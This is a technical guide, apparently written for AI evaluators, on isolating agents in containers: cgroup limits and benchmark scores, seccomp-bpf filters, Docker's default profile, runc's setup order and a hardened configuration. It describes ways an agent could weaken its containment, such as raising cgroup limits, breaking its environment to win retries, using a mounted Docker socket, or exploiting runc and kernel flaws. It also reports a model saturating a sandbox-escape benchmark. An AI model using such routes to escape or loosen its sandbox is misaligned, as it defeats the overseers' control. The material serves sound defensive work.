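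An agent that can write to its own cgroup's limit files, such as `memory.max`, could raise its limits, so the evaluator should make the cgroup directory read-only inside the sandbox or hide it. Some tasks need to create cgroups, for example to run containers inside the sandbox. For these, the evaluator can make the sample's directory, `cgroup.procs` and `cgroup.subtree_control` writable, but not the files that set its limits. The agent can then divide its allowance among child cgroups without exceeding it.

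An evaluator should also check that the limits work. *AOS-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents manage computing workloads. Its containers ran on gVisor, which relies on the host's cgroups for resource limits. Readings from the containers showed the intended memory limit of 8 GiB, but actual use sometimes exceeded it.

### How limits change scores

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured the effect of resource limits on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. The company began the work after its own scores didn't match the public leaderboard and as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Anthropic's Kubernetes cluster guaranteed that amount but killed any container that went over it, even briefly. The leaderboard used a provider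 that let containers exceed it for short periods.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. It used the same Claude model, harness and tasks for each setting.

| Resources allowed | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No statistically clear difference (p = 0.40) |
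| No limit | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (p < 0.01) |

Fewer crashes explain only part of the gain. Between three times the recommended amount and no limit, infrastructure errors fell by 1.6 points but the score rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than half of the increase would remain unexplained. According to Anthropic, ample resources let agents use methods that would otherwise fail. In one task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of Python data-science packages, and under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

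Anthropic treats the middle setting, three times the recommended amount, as a reasonable ceiling because it removed most of the crashes without clearly raising the score. But scores across the moderate settings still differed by almost 2 points, and noise could hide a real effect of that size.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, which consists of software repairs. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each at different memory settings, and five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one attempt per problem varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which attempt they used. An evaluator who runs each problem once would probably not notice an effect as small as that of memory.

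Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, tested 13 closed models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 both with its limits and without its memory and time limits. They ran every model five times in each setting. These are some of the results:

| Model | With limits | Without limits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 points |
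| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 points |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8% | 73.7% | 4.9 points |

The reported gain was about 5 to 10 points, but for individual models it ranged from 0.7 to 11.9. GPT-5.2-codex led GPT-5.2 by 6 points with limits but trailed it by about a point without them. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 4 or 5 points either way, so this reversal could be partly chance. Even so, a comparison between two models is hard to interpret if they ran under different limits.

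The researchers removed the memory and time limits together, so the study can't show how much each contributed to the gain. Most of the gain came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly timed out, five of which they name. Those five are 5.6% of the benchmark, so solving them reliably would be enough to produce a gain in the reported range. Time limits may therefore matter more than memory limits here. Their effects are also hard to separate in practice, because a sample with less processor time gets less done before the same deadline.

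Resource limits can also distort comparisons between ways of using a model. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (2026) compared two agents working as a team on Terminal-Bench with pairs of independent attempts. The teammates shared one container and its limits, while each independent agent had the full allowance, so some of any difference in results could come from resources rather than teamwork.

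### Which failures count

A score also depends on how the evaluator treats runs that crash. Gupta and colleagues count every failure against the model, including those the infrastructure caused. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) instead excludes infrastructure errors from its analysis of Terminal-Bench, which removed about 27% of the runs. This could bias the comparison if crashes are more common on tasks that are difficult or use a lot of memory. Evaluators sometimes leave out whole problems too. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure difficulties.

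*InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that administer computer systems, repeats a run if the environment fails to start, but counts anything that goes wrong after the agent starts work. Otherwise an agent could get another attempt by breaking its own environment. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which asks agents to make programs faster, excludes runs that the infrastructure cancelled but scores those in which the agent ran out of memory.

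The second rule is fair only if the memory limit is reasonable. A kill at the recommended amount may come from a brief spike in a sound approach, while a kill at three times that amount more likely reflects the agent's choices. Agents should also be told their limits, which `/proc/meminfo` usually doesn't show. AOS-Bench puts the container's processor count and memory size in the prompt.

### What an evaluator should publish

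Anthropic recommends giving two values for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the container is killed. The evaluator should choose them so that scores at the two values differ by no more than noise. Kubernetes supports this because it places a pod only on a machine with enough unreserved memory for the pod's request and enforces the limit separately. Anthropic also advises being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the configurations are documented and match.

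To make its scores interpretable, an evaluation report should therefore include:

- the guaranteed and maximum memory for each task, and whether swap was available
- the processor quota, any fixed set of processors, and the time limit
- the processor model and total memory of the host, the container runtime, and the number of samples that ran at once
- the number of out-of-memory kills, timeouts and infrastructure failures, with the rule for scoring or repeating each
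- the number of runs per task and the dates of the runs

*Accelerate Bench* publishes much of this. Its tasks have four or eight processor cores, between 4 and 32 GiB of memory and an eight-hour limit. It also names the processor model of its hosts. Dates matter because Anthropic noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because its models responded more slowly when traffic was heavy. Anthropic hasn't measured this effect formally but suggests spreading runs over several times and days.

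## Seccomp-bpf and which system calls a process can make

A process that stays within its cgroup's limits can still make any of Linux's system calls, and each call runs code in the host's kernel. Linux has more than 300, and most programs have no use for many of them. Seccomp, short for secure computing, lets a process give up the calls it doesn't need, so it can no longer reach much of the kernel code behind them.

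Seccomp's oldest mode, strict mode, allows a thread only four system calls: `read`, `write`, `_exit` and `sigreturn`, which returns from a signal handler. This is enough for a program that only computes on data it receives, but a shell couldn't run under it. Since Linux 3.5, a process can instead supply a filter, a small program that the kernel runs on each system call to determine how to handle it. Filters use the language of the Berkeley Packet Filter (BPF), which dates from 1992 and originally selected network packets, hence the name seccomp-bpf.

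The kernel documentation, *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, states that "System call filtering isn't a sandbox". It describes filtering as a tool for sandbox developers to combine with other controls. For example, a filter can prevent a process from using the kernel's module loader, but it can't hide one file from a process that is allowed to read others.

### From installation to verdict

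To install a filter, a process without special privileges first sets its `no_new_privs` flag, then passes the filter to the kernel with the `seccomp` system call. From then on, the kernel checks each system call the process makes against the filter before executing it.

Some programs, such as `sudo`, run with their owner's privileges, usually root's, no matter who starts them. Once a process has set the `no_new_privs` flag, neither it nor its descendants can gain privileges by starting such a program, and they can't clear the flag. The Linux man page *seccomp(2)* explains the danger this prevents. A privileged program may do part of its work as root and then call `setuid` to become an ordinary user. If the person who started it could attach a filter that skipped `setuid` and reported success, the program would keep running as root.

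A process that holds `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` in its user namespace can install a filter without setting the `no_new_privs` flag. The runtime runc can therefore install a container's filter while runc still has its privileges, and `sudo` continues to work inside the container. An evaluator can also set `no_new_privs` for the container, which removes one way for an agent to become root but breaks any task that relies on `sudo`.

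The filter's only input is a fixed record of 64 bytes. When Python opens `notes.txt` on a 64-bit x86 machine, the record contains the following:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| System call number | 257, which means `openat` |
| Architecture | `0xC000003E`, which means 64-bit x86 |
| Instruction pointer | The address of the instruction that made the call |
| Argument 1 | A number that stands for the current directory |
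| Argument 2 | The address in Python's memory where the text `notes.txt` begins |
| Argument 3 | Flags that request read access |
| Arguments 4 to 6 | Values that don't matter for this call |

The filter returns a number that combines a verdict with up to 16 bits of data, such as an error code. The possible verdicts, from highest to lowest precedence, are:

| Verdict | What the kernel does |
|---|---|
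| `KILL_PROCESS` | Ends the whole process |
| `KILL_THREAD` | Ends only the thread that made the call |
| `TRAP` | Skips the call and sends the thread a signal, which the program can handle |
| `ERRNO` | Skips the call and returns the error code that the filter chose |
| `USER_NOTIF` | Pauses the call and asks a supervisor program what to do |
| `TRACE` | Hands the call to a tracing program, such as a debugger, which can change or skip it |
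| `LOG` | Runs the call and records it |
| `ALLOW` | Runs the call |

If the filter returns an unknown action, the kernel kills the process. `KILL_THREAD` is rarely a good choice because the remaining threads may depend on what the killed thread was doing.

For evaluations, the main choice is between killing the process and returning an error. An error lets the program continue, and an agent that reads the message can try something else. The failure may also be hard to recognise. In an example in *seccomp(2)*, a filter blocks `write` calls made by the command `whoami`, which starts normally and then prints nothing. Evaluators can have the kernel log a filter's refusals to help distinguish them from the agent's mistakes.

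### Why an agent can't remove its filter

A child process inherits its parent's filters, and a process keeps its filters when it replaces itself with another program through `execve`. If the container's shell has a filter, so does every interpreter, compiler and test suite that the agent starts from it.

A process can add filters if its existing ones allow the necessary call, but Linux has no operation for removing one. The kernel runs every filter on each call, starting with the most recent, and acts on the result with the highest precedence. If the container's filter returns `ERRNO` for `mount` and the agent adds a filter that returns `ALLOW` for everything, the kernel still refuses `mount` because `ERRNO` takes precedence over `ALLOW`. Runtimes can therefore leave the `seccomp` call available, which lets programs such as web browsers restrict their own components.

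This permanence creates a problem when a container starts. Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF*, explain that runc installs the filter, drops its privileges, and then uses `execve` to start the container's program. The filter must allow the calls runc needs for those last two steps, and because it keeps no record of earlier calls, it can't allow `execve` once and refuse it afterwards. A container that only runs a database server therefore keeps access to `execve` after startup, even though it no longer needs it. An agent's shell needs `execve` anyway to run commands.

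### A filter in nine instructions

The following filter allows a 64-bit x86 program to read, write and exit. BPF instructions are numeric codes, shown here in words.

```
0  load the architecture field
1  if it is 64-bit x86, continue; otherwise go to 8
2  load the system call number
3  if it is 0 (read), go to 7
4  if it is 1 (write), go to 7
5  if it is 231 (exit_group), go to 7
6  return ERRNO with error 1, "Operation not permitted"
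7  return ALLOW
8  return KILL_PROCESS
```

If a program under this filter reads from an open file, the kernel runs instructions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 7, then performs the read. If the program tries to open another file, call 257 matches none of the three tests, and instruction 6 returns an error. Jumps can only go forward, so a filter can't loop and always returns a decision. One filter can have at most 4,096 instructions, and all the filters on a thread together can have at most 32,768.

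The filter allows `exit_group` rather than `exit` because the C library's `exit` function calls `exit_group`. The system call that a library function makes can also change between versions. In glibc, the most widely used C library on Linux, the `open` function made the `open` system call until version 2.26 and has made `openat` since. A filter that allowed only the old call would have blocked the function after a routine upgrade.

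Instructions 0 and 1 are necessary because the same number can refer to different system calls. Most 64-bit x86 kernels also accept calls in the older 32-bit convention, which numbers them differently. Number 11 is `munmap`, which releases memory, in the 64-bit convention and `execve`, which starts a new program, in the 32-bit one. A filter that allowed number 11 without checking the architecture would allow both, even if its author meant to allow only `munmap`. The kernel documentation calls omitting this check the biggest pitfall in writing filters.

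A third convention, x32, has the same architecture value as 64-bit x86 but sets an extra bit in the call number. The nine-instruction filter refuses x32 calls because their numbers aren't on its list. A filter that listed forbidden calls and allowed the rest would miss forbidden calls made through x32 unless it tested for the extra bit. Lists of forbidden calls also become outdated whenever Linux adds a dangerous new call, so *seccomp(2)* strongly recommends listing allowed calls instead.

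### Why a filter can't judge a file path

In the record for `openat`, the second argument is the address of the file name in the program's memory. A filter can't read memory, so it can't distinguish `notes.txt` from a file of passwords. It can test the flags in the third argument, and so allow reading but refuse writing. Restricting access to particular files in a container requires the mount namespace and file permissions, or Landlock, a newer kernel feature for that purpose.

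The restriction is deliberate, because earlier tools that read paths from memory were open to a time-of-check to time-of-use race. A tool would read an acceptable path and approve the call, but another thread in the program could then replace the path before the kernel read it. A filter avoids the race by using only values that the program can no longer change.

Each numeric argument occupies 64 bits in the record the filter reads, but for many calls the kernel uses only the lower 32. A rule that refuses a particular value should ignore the upper 32 bits. Otherwise, a program could change them to avoid a match without changing what the call does.

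What a filter can check depends on where a call keeps its arguments, as the two calls that create processes, `clone` and `clone3`, show. `clone` takes its flags as a number, which Docker's filter compares bit by bit with `0x7E020000`, the combined flags for seven types of namespace. If the two numbers have no set bits in common, the filter allows the call. Starting an ordinary process typically uses the flags `0x01200011`, which the filter allows. A request for a new user namespace adds `0x10000000`, which is one of the combined flags, so the filter refuses it.

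`clone3` is a newer version of `clone` that takes the address of a structure containing the flags. A filter can't read that structure, so it can't tell requests for namespaces from harmless ones and has to allow or refuse every `clone3` call. Berrangé (2021) changed Docker's default seccomp profile so that `clone3` returns the error `ENOSYS`, which means that the kernel has no such call. glibc then tries `clone`, and the filter can check its flags. Berrangé made the same change to QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines.

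The error a profile returns for a blocked call can determine whether a program works. Users of older profiles discovered this after glibc 2.34 began to use `clone3` by default in 2021. According to Weimer (2021), in *RFC*, a message to glibc's developers, Ubuntu's Docker package was reported to return `EPERM`, "Operation not permitted", for the call. glibc treats that error as a real refusal and doesn't fall back to another call. FreeIPA, an identity-management software project, hit this problem in its tests on Microsoft's Azure and recorded it as a critical issue in *clone3 and glibc 2.34 in container*. An evaluator who writes a custom profile can cause similar failures by returning `EPERM` for calls that libraries treat as optional.

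### A kernel flaw with two routes

In April 2026, the pointer problem hindered Docker's response to Copy Fail, a privilege-escalation flaw in the kernel's cryptographic interface. The flaw let an ordinary user alter the kernel's cached copies of files the user was only supposed to read (Docker, 2026). Containers share that cache with the host, so the damage could spread beyond one container. Kernels going back to 2017 were affected, and many distributions had no fix ready when the flaw became public.

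Programs reach the interface by opening a socket with the address family `AF_ALG`. The address family is a plain number passed as the first argument of the `socket` call, so Docker could add a rule against it. But Linux also has an older call, `socketcall`, which combines `socket`, `connect` and other operations under one number and keeps their arguments in memory, where a seccomp filter can't read them. Docker Engine 29.4.2 blocked `socketcall` completely, which cut off network access for many 32-bit programs.

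Version 29.4.3 allowed `socketcall` again and moved the restriction to AppArmor and SELinux, the two main Linux security modules. These run their checks when the kernel creates the socket, whichever system call requested it. On a host that uses neither module, the profile leaves the `socketcall` route open, and only a kernel update removes the flaw.

Docker had the same problem earlier. Cormack, in *Revert "Block obsolete socket families in the default seccomp profile"*, withdrew a set of socket rules because programs could bypass them through `socketcall`. He advised users who wanted such rules to block all 32-bit calls as well. This is reasonable for evaluations whose tasks contain no 32-bit software. The block is still needed when the image has no 32-bit programs, because a 64-bit program can make 32-bit calls too.

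### Asking a supervisor to decide

With the `USER_NOTIF` verdict, the kernel pauses the call and sends the call's record to a supervisor, a trusted program outside the sandbox. The supervisor can read the process's memory, including the path that the filter couldn't read. It then returns a result or an error to the process, or tells the kernel to continue with the original call.

If the supervisor lets the call continue, the kernel reads the path from the process's memory again, and another thread may have changed it since the supervisor read it. This is the same race as before, so it is unsafe to approve a call based on its path.

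The supervisor can avoid the race by copying the path into its own memory and using that copy both to check the request and to open the file. The interface lets it then pass the resulting file descriptor to the process. However, the supervisor has access to the host's files and acts on requests from untrusted code, so a mistake in how it interprets a path could expose those files. Container managers use this method for a few calls, such as `mount`. gVisor can use seccomp to intercept calls, but it handles nearly all of them outside the host's kernel.

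Notification is also slow, since each call requires a switch to the supervisor and back. If the supervisor isn't running, the call fails with `ENOSYS`, so a supervisor crash may stop the agent's programs from working but doesn't let the calls through.

### io_uring and ioctl

io_uring lets a program place a list of operations, such as opening a file or sending data, in memory that it shares with the kernel. A single system call can then start many of them. The filter can rule on that call, but not on the operations in the list, so a filter that refuses `openat` has no effect on a file that the program opens through io_uring. The practical choice is to allow io_uring as a whole or refuse it. Docker's default profile refuses it, though for a different reason: its past vulnerabilities have allowed escapes from containers. The high share of kernel exploits that used io_uring in Google's reward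 programme supports that decision.

`ioctl` is a general call for controlling devices and other open files. Its arguments are a file descriptor, a request code and often an address. A filter can test the request code, but the code's meaning may depend on the device, and the filter can't determine which device a descriptor refers to. Blocking `ioctl` entirely isn't practical either, because ordinary programs use it, for example to read the width of the terminal. Docker's profile has allowed it without testing any argument. Isolation therefore depends on which devices the runtime makes available. This is especially important for GPUs, because programs control GPU drivers largely through `ioctl`.

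Some requests bypass filters because they don't involve a system call. A filter can't stop an agent from measuring time, for example, since on most machines the kernel gives each process a small library that can read the clock directly.

### Docker's default profile

Docker applies a default filter to every container unless the user supplies another or turns filtering off. The filter comes from a profile, a file that lists system calls by name, and the runtime translates this file into BPF instructions. The filter returns an error for any call unless the profile allows it.

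According to Docker's documentation, the profile disables "around 44 system calls out of 300+". That figure is out of date, as Docker had published it by February 2016. The table of significant blocked calls on the same page now has 55 entries, though the profile blocks a few of them only with certain arguments. In an earlier version of the source, from before Docker blocked io_uring, the main list of allowed calls had about 350 names. That list includes many variants of the same calls for different architectures, so its length isn't comparable with the "300+".

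These are some of the refusals and the reasons that Docker gives:

| System calls | Reason for refusing them |
|---|---|
| `mount`, `pivot_root`, `setns`, `unshare` | Changing mounts or namespaces should require privilege |
| `add_key`, `keyctl`, `request_key` | The kernel's store of keys has no namespace |
| `clock_settime`, `settimeofday` | The date has no namespace |
| `init_module`, `kexec_load`, `reboot` | They load code into the kernel, replace it or restart the host |
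| `perf_event_open` | It could reveal a lot of information about the host |
| `open_by_handle_at` | It caused an old container escape |
| `io_uring_setup` and two related calls | Vulnerabilities in them have allowed escapes |
| `socket`, for `AF_ALG` and `AF_VSOCK` only | `AF_ALG` sockets expose the Copy Fail flaw |

The filter is a second barrier for most of these calls, because the kernel also requires a capability that containers lack by default. Creating a user namespace is an exception. Linux may allow any process to do it, and the filter may then be the only barrier.

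The profile also changes with the container's capabilities. In the earlier source, giving a container `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` makes the profile allow 23 more calls, including `mount`, `bpf` and `unshare`, and removes the test on `clone`. An evaluator who grants this capability so that one task can mount a disk image therefore also loosens the filter.

The profile has to allow all the calls that common software needs to work with files, sockets, signals and memory, and to create processes and threads. It also allows `ptrace`, which debuggers use, on Linux 4.8 or later. On older kernels, a tracing program could change a call after the filter had approved it. The kernel documentation still describes this as current behaviour, but *seccomp(2)* limits it to versions before 4.8, and Docker's profile uses the same cutoff.

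The documentation isn't reliable for every call. For example, it lists `socketcall` as refused, although version 29.4.3 allowed it again. To be sure, one can make the call inside a container on the evaluation host and check the error.

### Tighter profiles for known programs

A profile that suits almost all software allows any one program far more system calls than it needs. Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* that Docker leaves more than 250 calls available, and they try to derive a shorter list for each program.

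The simplest way to find which calls a program needs is to run it and record them, which the `LOG` verdict makes easy. The list omits calls the program didn't make during the recording, such as those for handling a full disk, so a filter based on it may break the program months later. The alternative is to analyse the code of the program and its libraries for every call they could make. This finds rare calls but also includes calls that never occur, mainly because a program may choose which function to run only while it is running, so the analysis has to assume many possibilities.

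Zhan and colleagues combine the two in a system called sysverify, which builds a generous list of allowed calls by analysis and uses it as the filter. When the program makes one of the doubtful calls, added kernel code checks the chain of functions that led to it and refuses the call if the chain doesn't match the analysis. They report that this mitigates an average of about 71 known vulnerabilities per program. Because that figure covers only known flaws and counts them all equally, it is better evidence that unused calls expose a lot of code than of how many attacks a filter would stop.

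Restricting arguments can reduce the exposed code further. For Zhan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems*, the researchers counted the kernel functions that ran when they made the same call with different arguments:

| Call | Any arguments tested | First argument fixed | First two arguments fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
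| `socket` | 299 functions | 214 to 267 | 196 to 252 |
| `mmap`, which maps memory | 144 functions | 116 to 138 | 107 to 134 |

Even the tightest setting left about two thirds of the functions for `socket` in use. Blocking a call that a program doesn't need removes that call's entry point completely, so restricting arguments is mainly worth the effort for calls the program needs.

Another approach is to change the filter over time. Servers often need many calls while starting and fewer once they are running. A process can tighten an ordinary filter after startup but can't add calls to it, so the startup filter must also allow any calls needed only later. Jia and colleagues wrote a version of seccomp that uses a more powerful language, extended BPF, in which filters can record which phase a program has reached. It reduced the attack surface of the startup phase by up to 55.4% compared with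 ordinary filters. It requires a modified kernel, so evaluators can't just turn it on.

### When the program is an agent

All these methods require having the program before writing the filter. With an agent, the evaluator knows the task and the container image but not which programs will run. The agent may install packages, compile its own code or attach a debugger to a failing test.

Recording trial runs helps less than it would for a server, because the record depends on which models made the runs. Another model may solve the same task with different tools, as in Anthropic's Terminal-Bench runs, and a filter built from the first model's runs could make it fail for reasons unrelated to ability. A tight filter, like a memory limit, becomes part of the task, so scores obtained under different filters may not be comparable.

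It therefore makes sense to give the agent's own container a broad profile such as Docker's, and to remove only calls that no task in the evaluation needs, which might include 32-bit calls. Samples often contain other programs known in advance, such as a database or a service that checks answers, and generated profiles suit those well. The exception is a server that the agent is supposed to break into, because a tight filter might block the intended solution.

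If the log shows that the filter refused a system call shortly before a task failed, the evaluator can check whether the agent attempted something forbidden or an ordinary tool needed an unusual call. If a mistake in the profile caused the refusal, the evaluator should rerun the sample.

### What filtering costs

The time a filter adds to a program depends on how often the program makes system calls and how many filter instructions the kernel runs for each. In the nine-instruction example, `read` takes five instructions and `exit_group` seven. A profile that names hundreds of calls can require a long series of comparisons, and calls near the end of the list take longest. Stacked filters add more time, partly because the kernel's protections against Spectre, a class of processor flaw, slow the step from one filter to the next.

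The kernel reduces this overhead in two ways. It translates filters into a newer internal form, which Jia and colleagues say runs up to four times faster on 64-bit x86 than the original instructions. Since version 5.11, it can also record which calls a filter always allows, whatever their arguments, and skip the filter for those calls.

Jia and colleagues found that more extensive caching of earlier check results improved application performance by up to 10%, so checking had been taking about a tenth of the running time in the worst case they report. A program that mostly computes makes few system calls and would lose much less time. For most agent tasks, waiting for the model takes far longer than any filter's checks, but a benchmark that scores program speed should use the same profile in every run.

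## How a container runtime combines the three layers

Namespaces, cgroups and seccomp filters are separate kernel features that a container runtime must apply to the same process. Docker normally uses runc, which does most of the setup before the agent's first command runs, while runc still has root privileges. Isolation therefore depends on the order of runc's steps as well as on the settings.

### From configuration to first instruction

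When a harness starts a sample, a background program called the Docker daemon translates the evaluator's settings into a file named `config.json`. runc receives this file with the image's unpacked files and then takes these steps:

1. runc starts a second copy of itself, which will become the container's first process. The original copy stays outside and supervises.
2. The outer copy creates a cgroup and moves the inner copy into it. It also sets the resource limits before the container's program starts.
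3. The inner copy creates the namespaces, beginning with the user namespace if the container has one.
4. It mounts the image's files, a new `/proc`, a few basic devices and any directories the evaluator has shared. It then makes this tree the root with `pivot_root` and detaches the host's tree.
5. It hides some files in `/proc` and `/sys`, such as `/proc/kcore`, which exposes the machine's memory, and makes others read-only. It also selects the AppArmor or SELinux profile, which takes effect in step 8.
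6. It sets the `no_new_privs` flag if the configuration asks for it, drops the capabilities the container shouldn't have and switches to the configured user.
7. It installs the seccomp filter.
8. It calls `execve`, which replaces runc with the container's program.

The runtime creates the cgroup first so that every later process starts inside it. It creates the user namespace before the other namespaces because each of those belongs to the user namespace its creating process was in.

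Building the file tree requires capabilities that step 6 removes and system calls that Docker's filter blocks, so runc has to finish building it before those restrictions apply. Docker's AppArmor profile also forbids mounting, so the profile takes effect only when runc executes the program.

If the configuration doesn't set `no_new_privs`, runc has to install the filter before it drops `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, so steps 6 and 7 partly swap places. Jia and colleagues described this order.

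The agent's commands usually run later, through `docker exec`. For each one, runc starts a process in the existing cgroup and namespaces and repeats steps 6 to 8. The command therefore gets the same filter and profile as the container's first program.

### A hardened configuration for one sample

Inspect can read a sample's sandbox settings from a Docker Compose file. The following one suits a task that needs no network and no root access:

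```yaml
services:
  default:
    image: eval-task:1.0
    init: true
    command: sleep infinity
    user: "1000:1000"
    network_mode: none
    cap_drop: [ALL]
    security_opt:
      - no-new-privileges:true
    mem_limit: 4g
    memswap_limit: 4g
    cpus: 2
    pids_limit: 512
    storage_opt:
      size: 10G
```

Docker sets up user namespaces for the whole daemon rather than for one container, so the evaluator also needs this line in the host's `/etc/docker/daemon.json`:

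```json
{ "userns-remap": "default" }
```

| Setting | Layer | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `image` | Mount namespace | Determines which files the sample sees |
| `init` | None | Runs a small program as process 1 that cleans up after finished processes |
| `command` | None | Keeps the container running while the harness sends commands |
| `user` | File permissions | Runs commands as user 1000 instead of root |
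| `network_mode` | Network namespace | Leaves only the loopback device |
| `cap_drop` | Capabilities | Removes every capability, even for a process that becomes root |
| `no-new-privileges` | Privileges | Stops programs such as `sudo` from raising a process's privileges |
| `mem_limit` | Cgroup | Sets `memory.max` to 4 GiB |
| `memswap_limit` | Cgroup | Allows no swap, because it equals the memory limit |
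| `cpus` | Cgroup | Sets `cpu.max` to `200000 100000` |
| `pids_limit` | Cgroup | Sets `pids.max` to 512 |
| `storage_opt` | File-system quota | Limits what the sample can write to its own file tree |
| `userns-remap` | User namespace | Makes root in the container an ordinary user on the host |

The Compose file has no seccomp setting because Docker applies its default filter unless configured otherwise. Docker also applies its AppArmor profile by default on hosts that use AppArmor. Kubernetes, by contrast, runs containers without a seccomp filter unless the pod or the machine's configuration specifies one. In a pod, `seccompProfile: RuntimeDefault` applies a filter, and `allowPrivilegeEscalation: false` sets `no_new_privs`.

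The disk limit works only on certain storage, such as an XFS file system with project quotas, and Docker fails to create the container on unsupported storage. With `userns-remap`, Docker uses the same range of host users for every container, so a process that escaped from one sample could own the files of another. Kubernetes avoids this by giving each pod its own range.

When a task requires the agent to install packages, the evaluator can run the container as root and add back a few capabilities, such as those for changing file owners and switching users. The user namespace still prevents the agent's root account from having special privileges on the host.

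### What each layer stops

| Threat | Namespaces | Cgroups | Seccomp filter | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files of the host or another sample | Hide them | No effect | Can't judge file paths | Files in shared directories, and open descriptors |
| Stopping another sample's processes | Hide them | No effect | Little effect | Nothing, unless the samples share a PID namespace |
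| Using up memory, processor time or process IDs | No effect | Limit it | No effect | Competition for disk space, bandwidth and processor caches |
| Changing the host's date or loading kernel code | A user namespace prevents it | No effect | Refuses the calls | Both actions, if the evaluator grants the capability without a user namespace |
| Attacking a kernel flaw through a blocked call | Little effect | No effect | Stops it | The same flaw, if another call reaches it |
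| Attacking a kernel flaw through an allowed call | Little effect | No effect | No effect | The attack |
| Exploiting a flaw in the runtime | A user namespace can limit the damage | No effect | Little effect | Anything the runtime does as root on the host |
| Sending data to an outside server | Stop it if the sample has no connection | No effect | Can't judge destinations | Any data, once the sample has an open connection |
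| Finding answers in the sample's own files | No effect | No effect | No effect | The answers |

Capabilities and file permissions aren't in the table, but capability checks back up the filter for most of the dangerous calls, so a mistake in one doesn't necessarily break the isolation. Only cgroups protect against a process exhausting memory or processor time, so nothing else in the table makes up for a missing limit.

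### Settings that cancel the layers

Docker's `privileged` option gives a container every capability and access to the host's devices. It also turns off the seccomp filter and the AppArmor profile, and stops hiding files in `/proc`. The namespaces and cgroup limits remain, so `ps` still lists only the container's processes and the container looks isolated from inside.

Developers often enable this option for a narrow reason. In an example from shayon.dev, a developer wants a second sandbox inside the container and needs `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` to mount a new `/proc` for it. Enabling the option gives the sandbox a separate process list but removes most other protection. Granting only `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` is better, but it still loosens Docker's filter. Running the inner sandbox in a user namespace can avoid the need to grant that capability. A task that has to run whole containers is safer in a virtual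 machine.

Mounting a large part of the host filesystem into a container can make its namespaces irrelevant. Write access is the greater danger, but even read-only access to a home directory may reveal passwords and cloud credentials. The evaluator can avoid both risks by sharing only a directory made for that sample, or by copying the files into the container.

Some tasks mount the Docker daemon's control socket, normally `/var/run/docker.sock`, in the agent's container so that the agent can build or start other containers. The daemon usually runs as root and starts containers with whatever settings its client requests, so an agent that can use the socket effectively has root on the host, however restricted its own container is. Mounting the socket read-only doesn't limit what the agent can request. A task that needs Docker should have its own daemon inside a virtual machine.

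Granting a container extra capabilities exposes kernel code that the default settings protect. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe two kernel flaws from spring 2026 that let attackers gain privileges on machines in Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), the company's hosted Kubernetes service. Clusters in GKE's Autopilot mode, which has stricter defaults, were safe unless the customer had turned off the seccomp filter or allowed `CAP_NET_ADMIN`. An evaluator might do either to get one networking task working.

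*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview saturates the public tasks of SandboxEscapeBench, all of which contain deliberately introduced weaknesses of known kinds.

### Flaws in the runtime

Between steps 3 and 7, runc works with files from the container's image while it still has privileges the container will never get. If it mishandles one of those files, the image can affect what runc does. In November 2025, *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (Sarai, 2025) disclosed three high-severity flaws of this type. They were logic errors, some of them race conditions, in how runc prepared protected files. All three could let a malicious container write to kernel settings in `/proc` and take over the host.

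Two of the flaws occurred after `pivot_root`, so they couldn't directly expose the host's files. This only partly limited the damage, because parts of `/proc` control the whole machine.

The fix was to upgrade to runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 or 1.4.0-rc.3. Distributions also issue their own packages, which Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) announced for that system. For hosts that couldn't upgrade at once, the advisory assessed several settings:

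| Setting | Did it help? |
|---|---|
| User namespace that excludes the host's root user | Yes, for two of the three flaws |
| Non-root user with `no_new_privs` | Yes, for the same two |
| Running runc itself without root | Yes, for most effects of the third |
| AppArmor or SELinux | Not reliably, because the third flaw could bypass them |

The hardened configuration above has the first two settings, so it would still have needed the upgrade.

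An attacker could exploit these flaws only by influencing how a container started, for example through a malicious image or Dockerfile (the recipe for building an image). An agent inside a container that the evaluator had built and started normally couldn't do this. The risk was greater for evaluators who ran benchmark images from unknown sources or let agents build images on the host.

Sarai understood that two other runtimes, crun and youki, had similar flaws. The developers of LXC, an older container system, consider any container without a user namespace fundamentally insecure and don't treat escapes from one as security bugs. Evaluators could reasonably consider these containers insecure too, at least when agents have root in them.

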